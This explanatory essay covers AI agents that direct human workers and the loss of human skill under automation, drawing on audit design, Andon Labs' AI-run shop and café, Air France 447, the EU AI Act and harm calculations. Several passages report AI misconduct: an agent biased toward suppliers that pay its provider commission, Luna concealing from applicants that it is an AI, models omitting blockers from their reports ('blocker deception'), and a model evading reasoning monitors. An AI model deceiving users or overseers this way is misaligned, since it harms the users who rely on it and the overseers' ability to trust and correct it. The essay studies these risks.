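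The test would also need to be large. Suppose the agent is poor at finding bargains, so it chooses the $95 supplier 50% of the time when that supplier pays no commission, and 55% of the time when the supplier pays one. The bias costs the owner an average of 75 cents per purchase, too little for him to notice. Over a million purchases, users lose $750,000 and the provider earns $475,000 in extra commission. Auditors would need about 1,600 purchases with the commission and 1,600 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting this bias.

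This design also helps distinguish disloyalty from incompetence, which can't be done from a single purchase. An agent that is merely bad at shopping will make expensive mistakes regardless of who profits from them. If an agent makes more of these mistakes when its provider earns a commission, incompetence can't explain the difference.

Some kinds of disloyalty would require other tests. To test whether an agent sells pumps to people who only need to clean a filter, auditors would have to include machines whose faults a mechanic had already diagnosed. To check obedience, they could give the agent a lawful request that conflicted with its provider's interests, such as cancelling a subscription to the provider's own service. They would have to repeat these tests after each major update, since the provider can change the model or its instructions overnight. A record of the suppliers the agent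 considered would also help, provided it came from the software's search logs and not from the agent's later account.

Auditors would also need to give their test accounts realistic histories. An agent that knows its user well could deal honestly with a mechanic but overcharge a laundromat owner who has never questioned a price, so auditors who always posed as experts might find nothing wrong.

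## When people carry out an AI's instructions

An AI agent may find the right pump at the right price, but someone still has to fit it and check that the machine drains. The AI can plan the work and have a person do what software can't. Sometimes the AI needs a person because it lacks legal standing. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, an AI called Luna, which manages a shop in San Francisco, claimed to have signed the shop's lease, but the law required a human notary.

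### Why the arrangement may spread

AI can already explain many physical tasks that robots can't yet do. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect this gap to last for some time. Documents and screen recordings provide plenty of data on office work, but data on physical work is expensive to collect. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as it has trained one, but it would need years to build millions of robots, even from a perfect design.

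An employer might save money by pairing an AI with a lower-paid worker. Suppose a mechanic charges $120 for a repair, while an attendant who earns $18 an hour can do it in three hours with an AI's guidance. The employer pays $54 in wages and saves $66. On average, that saving disappears if the attendant is ten percentage points more likely than the mechanic to cause $660 worth of damage. The arrangement therefore suits work in which mistakes cause little damage or the AI's guidance is very reliable.

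### A tenfold increase in physical output

Davidson and Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, think human labour directed by AI could be the first stage of an "industrial explosion", in which physical production grows extremely fast. This stage would begin after AI had overtaken people at cognitive work, so many former office workers would take physical jobs. Next, robot factories would build more robot factories without human workers. Eventually, tiny machines would build things at an atomic scale.

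Workers would wear phones or other sensors with cameras and microphones. The AI would watch what each person did and give advice in real time. It would also use the combined data to reorganise whole factories and adjust the plans for large projects as work progressed. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold.

| Source of growth | Estimated effect | Basis |
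|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | The very best workers at a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3 times | Firms two standard deviations above the average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive |
| More manual workers | 2 times | Office workers move to physical work |

The three effects multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about 10. They call their work a rough research note and say they are uncertain about the size of each effect. With the lowest figures for workers and firms, and no extra workers, output would rise only about 2.6 times (1.5 × 1.7).

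Multiplying the effects also assumes that they are independent. Some firms are productive because they employ the best workers, so the estimate may count part of that advantage twice. Other firms have better machines, which advice can't provide. Davidson and Hadshar allow for this by using firms two standard deviations above the average instead of three. Doubling the number of workers wouldn't double output either, unless the new workers also had tools, materials and space.

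The estimate depends most on whether instructions can make an average worker perform like the best one. Guidance produced much smaller average gains in customer support (15%) and taxi driving (5%). Those tools were far weaker than the AI Davidson and Hadshar have in mind, and neither study tested manual skill, so the results don't refute the estimate, but they give little reason to expect a doubling.

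### What instructions can't supply

An AI can tell someone how to free a seized bolt, but it can't give them the strength or control to do it. The beginners who could not yet steer an ultrasound probe had the same difficulty. If the best manual workers owe their speed to years of practice, advice will close only part of the gap between them and less experienced workers.

Skilled workers also rely on tacit knowledge, which they can't put into words. A mechanic may feel that a bolt is about to snap, but a camera doesn't record the resistance in her hand, and a beginner may not know to mention it.

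Safety rules limit who can carry out an AI's instructions, even when the instructions are good. US rules require employers to train workers before they service machines that could start unexpectedly, and some work, such as aircraft maintenance, requires certification. Workers may also object to wearing a camera all day. Davidson and Hadshar think AI direction could in principle spread quickly because it needs no new robots, but they expect the pace to depend on regulation and how well people can adapt. They also concede that higher productivity might mean less freedom.

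### Directions in warehouses, vans and repairs

Warehouse workers have followed spoken instructions from software for decades. They hear through a headset which shelf to go to and how many items to take. They then read out a number printed on the shelf, so the software can catch a mistake before the wrong item leaves the warehouse. In October 2025 Amazon presented smart glasses that help delivery drivers find the right parcels in the van, show them the way to the door and photograph the delivery. In repair work, companies have used smart glasses so that a distant expert can see what a technician sees and talk her through the job.

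The warehouse and delivery systems mostly tell people where to go and what to pick up, which already required little skill. The remote expert comes closer to having an unskilled worker do skilled work, but a person still provides the judgement. Replacing this expert with an AI would be a real test of Davidson and Hadshar's first stage.

Robots are beginning to enter the same workplaces. In *Amazon just put AI into human-trained store robots. Is this the future?*, Owens (2026) describes a convenience store trial in which people still provided much of the robots' training.

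### Hired by an agent, or by someone using one

RentAHuman, a marketplace built for AI agents to hire people, so far serves mainly human clients. In *Hire a human*, Pérez Colomé (2026) reports founder Alexander Liteplo as saying that people who run or use agents post most of the listings. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined 779 listings from 31 May 2026, all but one of them from RentAHuman. The client was labelled as human in 676 and as an agent or bot in 72. These labels are weak evidence, because Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) found in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* that workers have no reliable way to tell whether a person or an AI is hiring them.

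Fewer than half of the listings required physical action. Liteplo says the jobs are basic because the company is focusing on tasks anyone can do, although some clients want skilled work such as photography or software testing. In Budapest, someone earned $70 for spending two hours holding a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". An artist who wanted to try the site came up with the idea. Another listing, which gave no reason for the task, paid €9 for walking in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and recording a video.

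Far more people want this work than can get it. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles. YeckehZaare's searches found 980 listings on the site, including promotional posts, and clients had already cancelled more than half of them. Clients can hire many people through one listing, and the two figures are months apart, but the gap is still very large. A reporter describes earning nothing in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

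Clients who can't watch the work tend to ask for proof of it. Of the 779 listings, 37% asked for a photo, 31% for proof of identity and 19% for work, availability or evidence on several separate occasions. YeckehZaare points out that a posted price doesn't show how much a worker will have to reveal. Of the listings labelled as coming from an agent or bot, 75% asked for physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55% of those labelled human. But the first group came from only 20 account names, so a few unusual clients could explain the difference, and YeckehZaare chose the comparison after seeing the data.

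### A shop and a café with AI managers

Luna's shop, Andon Market, is a better test of AI management because the staff have regular jobs. Andon Labs, a start-up that looks for ways AI agents fail, signed a three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and the goal of making a profit, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that the human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves.

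Luna offered some applicants a job after a single phone call of five to 15 minutes, and sometimes did not tell them it was an AI unless they asked. It said that being an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing" because it would probably deter good applicants. That is a strong argument for disclosure, since people can't consent to working for an AI if they don't know about it.

In August 2026 the shop dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* calls this the first time an AI fired a human, but in The Next Web's account Luna acted much less independently. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. Andon Labs told Luna to look up the policy and judge whether the employee was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.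 Lukas Petersson, a founder of the company, thinks a human manager would have acted much sooner.

The company also gave an AI called Mona a lease and a budget for a café in Stockholm (PYMNTS, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, 2026). Mona advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by phone and made the offers, according to Fortune (2026). It was worse at running a kitchen. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) repeats Andon Labs' account that Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove. Mona then suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until staff pointed out that they would probably explode.

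In these experiments, the workers caught the AI's mistakes because they knew the kitchen, whereas the usual argument for AI guidance is that the AI prevents an inexperienced worker's mistakes. Someone hired for a single task through a marketplace would be less likely to know enough to object.

The shop had made sales but no profit when The Next Web wrote about it. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time, but a photograph KQED published in December 2026 shows a tablet in the shop displaying the name of a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2. The newer model may manage the shop better, so the early errors are a poor guide to how long AI managers will need this much help.

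### What workers gain and lose

Step-by-step direction could help people who now lack the training for better-paid work. Davidson and Hadshar think pay for physical work might rise during the first stage they describe, though they are less sure it would if many office workers started competing for that work. They also suggest that pay might become more equal, because people who follow the same AI's instructions are easier to substitute for one another. This resembles Garicano's "Great Compression". For example, an attendant might earn more than before and a mechanic less.

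Workers who are easy to replace also have less bargaining power. An employee who knows how a particular kitchen works is hard to replace, but if the AI holds that knowledge, a newcomer can take over the same day. The worker also loses discretion, because the AI now does the planning that Braverman thought managers had taken from craftsmen. There is no evidence yet from the marketplaces that people get better-paid work in return.

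An AI has to monitor workers to direct them in real time. Luna, for example, watches the shop through security cameras. Recordings of a worker's movements can improve the AI's advice, but they can also help a company build the worker's replacement. RentAHuman's Y Combinator profile lists recording household chores to train robots among its uses. People can earn money from this work, but it makes such jobs less likely to exist later.

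Some people dislike working under an AI manager whatever the pay. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that others called it "nauseating and disgusting". Yet Luna, the AI manager, gave an employee who was often late months of warnings and extra training. An AI manager could be more lenient than a human one because it is more patient or because it forgets, and both partly explain Luna's leniency.

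### Who gives the orders and who takes the blame

When an AI gives the orders, the principal is still the person or organisation that set its goal. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, the AI claims that it is responsible for the outcomes and that the shop's failure would be its own, and mentions approving orders and schedule changes without asking anyone. But Andon Labs provided the money and would bear the loss. It is the staff's legal employer and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on the AI's judgement alone.

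A marketplace worker may have no such employer to turn to. If a court treats the AI as its user's instrument, the worker can in principle claim payment from that user, but she first has to find out who the user is. YeckehZaare notes that a listing's label can't show who designed the task, supervised it or benefited from it.

The worker may be much easier to find than the principal when something goes wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes how blame can fall on the person nearest to a failure, even if that person had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology and the organisation behind it at the expense of the human operator.

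One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel made it appear closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misjudged what was happening and reduced the flow of cooling water, and they received much of the blame.

Someone who follows an AI's instructions is in an even weaker position, because the system supplies the decision as well as the information. If an AI tells the attendant to disconnect a hose before draining the machine, and he does it, he is the one who floods the floor. The owner can say that a sensible person would have refused, and the AI's provider can point to a warning that its software makes mistakes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) treats liability for an agent's dangerous or unlawful instructions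 as an open question. It also notes that steps that look harmless separately may be harmful together. A worker who sees only one of those steps has no reason to refuse it.

Milder versions of this problem happen without any accident. The Next Web describes two doctors who tried to buy mugs at Andon Market while Luna was offline. The employee there could not take any form of payment because nobody had given them permission. The café's baristas showed customers the source of such problems by displaying Mona's mistaken purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

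After a serious failure, a record of each instruction and the worker's response would help investigators distinguish bad advice from bad execution. It could show that the worker followed the AI exactly, or that he questioned a step and the AI told him to continue. But the record would also let his employer count every pause and mistake, so whether it protected him would depend on who could see it and what they could use it for.

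## What fading human skill does to safety

Lost expertise can lead to harm in three ways. People may be unable to take over when the AI stops working, they may approve bad work because they don't recognise it, and a harmful act that once required rare skill may become easier for others to commit. A record of instructions can't replace the skill needed to prevent an accident, though it can help investigators assign blame afterwards.

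### When automation hands back control

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem of the unprepared backup in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), decades before modern AI. She considered industrial plants where a computer runs the process and an operator takes over when something goes wrong. Engineers often automate because they think operators are unreliable, yet they leave operators whatever tasks they couldn't automate. These difficult tasks become harder because the computer does the easy work that used to keep operators in practice.

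An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Bainbridge argues that an experienced operator who has only watched the computer for a long time may control the plant like a beginner. Such an operator also struggles to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. Because operators take over mainly when something is wrong, they need more skill than usual when they have had the least practice.

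Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process, but in an emergency there is no time for this.

Bainbridge's argument also applies to AI guidance. She writes that operators who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than those who work out the steps themselves, and get no practice in thinking. She finds it ironic that employers train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover the situation. She also mentions a concern that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned by running them manually, and that later generations would lack this experience. She explains why skill should fade but doesn't estimate how fast.

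The crash of Air France flight 447 is a well-documented case of a failed handover from autopilot to pilots. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with the captain resting and two copilots at the controls. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, concluded in its *Final Report* (2012) that ice crystals had probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became unreliable and the autopilot disconnected. One copilot pulled the nose up too far, and within a minute the aircraft was outside its safe flight limits. It then stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift.

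The original fault disrupted each speed display for about a minute at most. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

This looks more like a failure to learn a skill than the loss of one. The copilots had no in-flight training in manual flying at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. They had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning. Ordinary flights didn't give them practice in flying manually at cruising height, because the autopilot flew the aircraft there.

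The aircraft's design made the pilots' task harder. The cockpit did not display the angle at which the wings met the air, which determines whether an aircraft stalls. The computer also treated readings of this angle as invalid when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, which silenced the stall warning. When the pilot lowered the nose, as he needed to, the warning came back. At least twice he apparently responded by pulling the nose up again.

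A French lower court acquitted Air France and Airbus in 2023 over the 2009 Atlantic crash, but an appeals court convicted both of corporate manslaughter in May 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). Airways reports that the appeals court named inadequate pilot training among the known risks that should have led to earlier action. Both companies said they would appeal. The conviction shifts some of the blame from the pilots to the organisations that decided what they would practise.

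### Supervisors who can't judge the work

An AI can also do harm without malfunctioning if its supervisor approves its bad work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. The 2025 paper against fully autonomous agents, which Mitchell and Ghosh also co-wrote, relied on people to keep some control.

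Researchers describe an agent's user as having two jobs, getting the work done and watching for mistakes. The agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them and frequently requests permission, so people stop paying attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes automated tests. People are also more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own.

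Training could make this worse. If a developer trains an agent on people's approvals, and tired supervisors approve anything that reads well, the training will reward fluent explanations even when the work is flawed. The agent's work would then become harder to supervise as its approval ratings improved.

Mitchell and colleagues present no new data, and some of the evidence they cite is weak. One study they use recorded the brain activity of people writing essays with AI. Margondai and colleagues point out that it had only 54 participants and that a published comment has identified problems with its analysis. Margondai and colleagues also cite two reviews, one of 79 classroom studies and one of 54, which found that calculators improved students' skills. People may adapt to AI too. Mitchell and colleagues reply that following an agent's plan while the agent carries it out is much harder than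 judging a search result, and that agents are improving too fast for people to adjust.

Experts accept some wrong advice, but how often varies by job. In one study, management consultants given AI for a problem it handled badly found the right answer less often than those without it. In another, clinical officers in Kenya often ignored good advice. Neither study followed people through years of AI use, so neither shows whether people accept more bad advice as their skill fades. Mitchell and colleagues report that experts are especially likely to rely too much on AI when they work slightly outside their field, such as when a programmer uses an unfamiliar language.

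Supervisors may also have to notice what an agent leaves out. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that, in two tests, its new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra had. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this under "Blocker Deception". However, the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, and OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

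Suppose the laundromat's owner asks an agent to check a pump against the washing machine's manual before ordering it. The agent can't open the manual, orders the pump anyway and reports only that it has placed the order. A mechanic might see that the connector is wrong for that machine. The owner has no reason to doubt the report, and reading it more carefully wouldn't reveal the mistake.

### What European law requires of overseers

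The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware that they may trust it too much, overrule it and stop it. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

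Organisations that use high-risk AI systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them, under the rules reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. Competence could include being able to do the work without the AI, but the EU AI Act doesn't specify this or require overseers to practise unaided. An overseer who is aware of the tendency to trust AI too much can still miss a mistake.

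*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess whether human oversight works. An inspector can more easily confirm that a system has a stop button than that its overseer would know when to press it.

These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. An AI that interviews job applicants, as Mona did for the café in Stockholm, would probably have to meet the oversight rules from December 2027, but a personal agent that buys a pump probably wouldn't have to meet them at all.

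### Scarce skill as a barrier to misuse

Some harmful acts are rare partly because few people have the skill to carry them out, and guidance that helps beginners with useful work could also help someone with bad intentions. OpenAI treats its recent models as highly capable in biology and chemistry when assessing this kind of risk. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does so, as does the later card for GPT-6.2, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI adds safeguards to models with this rating. The rating doesn't mean that anyone has used the models to cause such harm, and instructions alone can't replace all practical skill. But keeping professionals in practice doesn't reduce this risk, because it depends on what AI will help other people do.

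### Where insisting on human skill costs lives

If an AI makes fewer dangerous mistakes than people do, keeping people in charge to preserve their skill will hurt some of those they serve. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. By the company's own analysis, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, 2026).

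If the comparison is right, human drivers have about 5.6 times as many injury crashes as driverless cars over the same distance (1 / 0.18). A person who drove one mile in ten to stay in practice, and took a driverless car for the rest, could expect about 46% more injury crashes than someone who always took the driverless car.

But a good average can hide failures in unusual situations. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was injured, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but continued to serve city streets. California could do this without stranding many people because most can still drive or find a driver. If few people could drive, regulators would find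 it much harder to take unsafe cars off the road.

The comparison is more extreme in medicine. Margondai and colleagues describe a test on 304 difficult published cases, in which an AI system diagnosed at least 80% correctly and 21 doctors averaged 20%. The doctors were generalists who could not look things up or consult colleagues, so the gap would probably be smaller in a hospital.

Margondai and colleagues discuss a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, and conclude that a person and an AI together often do worse than the better of the two would alone. Most of the experiments used older and simpler AI, so they don't show how people would do with current systems, but they cast doubt on the assumption that a human check always improves the result.

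### When skill loss outweighs the gain

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Let *e* be the share of tasks in which the AI makes a harmful mistake, *c* the share of these mistakes that a person catches, *o* the share of tasks for which the AI is unavailable, and *u* the share in which a person working alone makes a harmful mistake. The expected number of harmful mistakes per task is

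(1 − *o*) × *e* × (1 − *c*) + *o* × *u*.

Without AI, the number is *u*. Skill loss lowers *c* and raises *u*. Suppose a practised person makes a harmful mistake in 10% of tasks, while the AI makes one in 4% and is unavailable for 1%. The figures in the table are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| | AI mistakes caught (*c*) | Mistakes when working alone (*u*) | Harmful mistakes per 10,000 tasks |
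|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 10% | 1,000 |
| AI, with skill intact | 50% | 10% | 208 |
| AI, with some skill lost | 25% | 20% | 317 |
| AI, with most skill lost | 0% | 50% | 446 |

When people who use AI lose most of their skill, they make more than twice as many mistakes as they would with the same AI if they had stayed skilled. Even then, they make fewer than half as many mistakes as without AI. It could therefore be true both that skill loss is dangerous and that AI still saves lives.

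The loss would cancel the whole gain in this example only if the AI were unavailable for more than about 13% of tasks, or made harmful mistakes in more than about 9.6%. Most organisations would notice outages that frequent, but they might not notice a 9.6% error rate if nobody could recognise the errors.

However, the formula counts every mistake as equally harmful, and automation often hands over when the situation is already dangerous, as on flight 447. If a mistake during an outage does *s* times as much harm as any other, the total harm is 396 + 50*s* with AI and 990 + 10*s* without it. Using AI does more harm once *s* exceeds about 15. This assumes that a practised person would handle the dangerous cases as well as the ordinary ones, which favours the person. On the other hand, one technical fault could disable the AI at many hospitals at once, leaving no skilled colleagues elsewhere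 to take the patients.

The formula also leaves out supervisors who reject good work. This AI makes four mistakes in 100 tasks, so a supervisor who catches half of them prevents two. If she also spoils more than about 2% of its correct answers, she does more harm than good. If the AI's error rate fell to 0.4%, that limit would fall to about 0.2%. So as the AI improves, a supervisor needs better judgement but sees fewer mistakes to learn from.

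Bainbridge described checking a computer's decisions as an impossible task when the computer was installed because it makes better decisions than people. The person checking has no reliable way to tell which decisions to reject. Bainbridge thought an operator could at most judge whether the results seemed acceptable.

### Practice, tests and a second AI

Regular unaided practice is the most direct way to maintain a backup. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. In the example above, if people do 10% of the tasks alone and this keeps their skill intact, they and the AI make about 287 harmful mistakes per 10,000 tasks, compared with 446 if most skill is lost. Practice is worthwhile as long as it uses less than about 30% of the tasks. But if the AI's error rate were only 0.5%, the limit would be about 7%, because beyond that, giving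 people real work would cause more harmful mistakes than it prevented.

Simulators let pilots practise failures that would be too dangerous to practise in flight. But simulators can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems. The BEA found that pilots in a simulator usually know roughly which failure is coming, so they don't experience the surprise that disrupted the crew of flight 447. It recommended regular exercises in recovering from a stall by hand, including at high altitude.

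Testing can show whether practice is working. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches them. If the supervisor misses some, they suggest a break, a change of task or retraining. A supervisor who catches 10 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate from about 27% to 73%, so a test this small won't reveal a gradual decline. Testers can plant only the kinds of error they know about.

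Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often just to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Telling supervisors that some errors are deliberate might help, but then they may look for the planted errors rather than the dangerous ones. Mitchell and colleagues add that employers could use the results of such tests to judge staff, which would turn a safety check into workplace surveillance.

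A second AI can check far more work than a person and doesn't get tired. OpenAI monitors everything that GPT-6 Astra and similar models do in internal use, including their written reasoning. In the example, an AI checker that caught 80% of the first AI's mistakes would reduce the total from 446 to about 129 per 10,000 tasks, even if most human skill had gone. That is below the 208 with skilled supervisors. Outages would account for 50 of the 129, so people's ability to take over would matter more than their ability to check.

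This result depends on the two AIs making different mistakes. If a shared blind spot made the checker miss everything in half of the cases where the first AI was wrong, the total would be about 288. A checker can also be much too lenient, like the AI judge that passed far more of GPT-5.5's freelance work than people did. An agent might also learn to avoid detection. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Someone also has to notice when the checker stops working, a problem that Bainbridge raised about alarm systems.

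Practice, testing and a second AI protect against different failures. An AI checker may be the best way to catch routine mistakes, but it can't help in an outage that disables both AIs. Practice prepares people for an outage, and testing shows whether they are ready.

How ready people must be to take over depends on whether the work can stop safely. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. The laundromat's owner can hang an out-of-order sign on a broken machine and wait for a mechanic, provided mechanics are still available. Nobody can shut down an aircraft in flight, so its pilots have to stay in practice even if they rarely need to take over. Bainbridge thought a reliable automatic response was essential for processes that can fail too quickly for anyone to step in. She concluded that if engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were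 unacceptable, they should not build the process.
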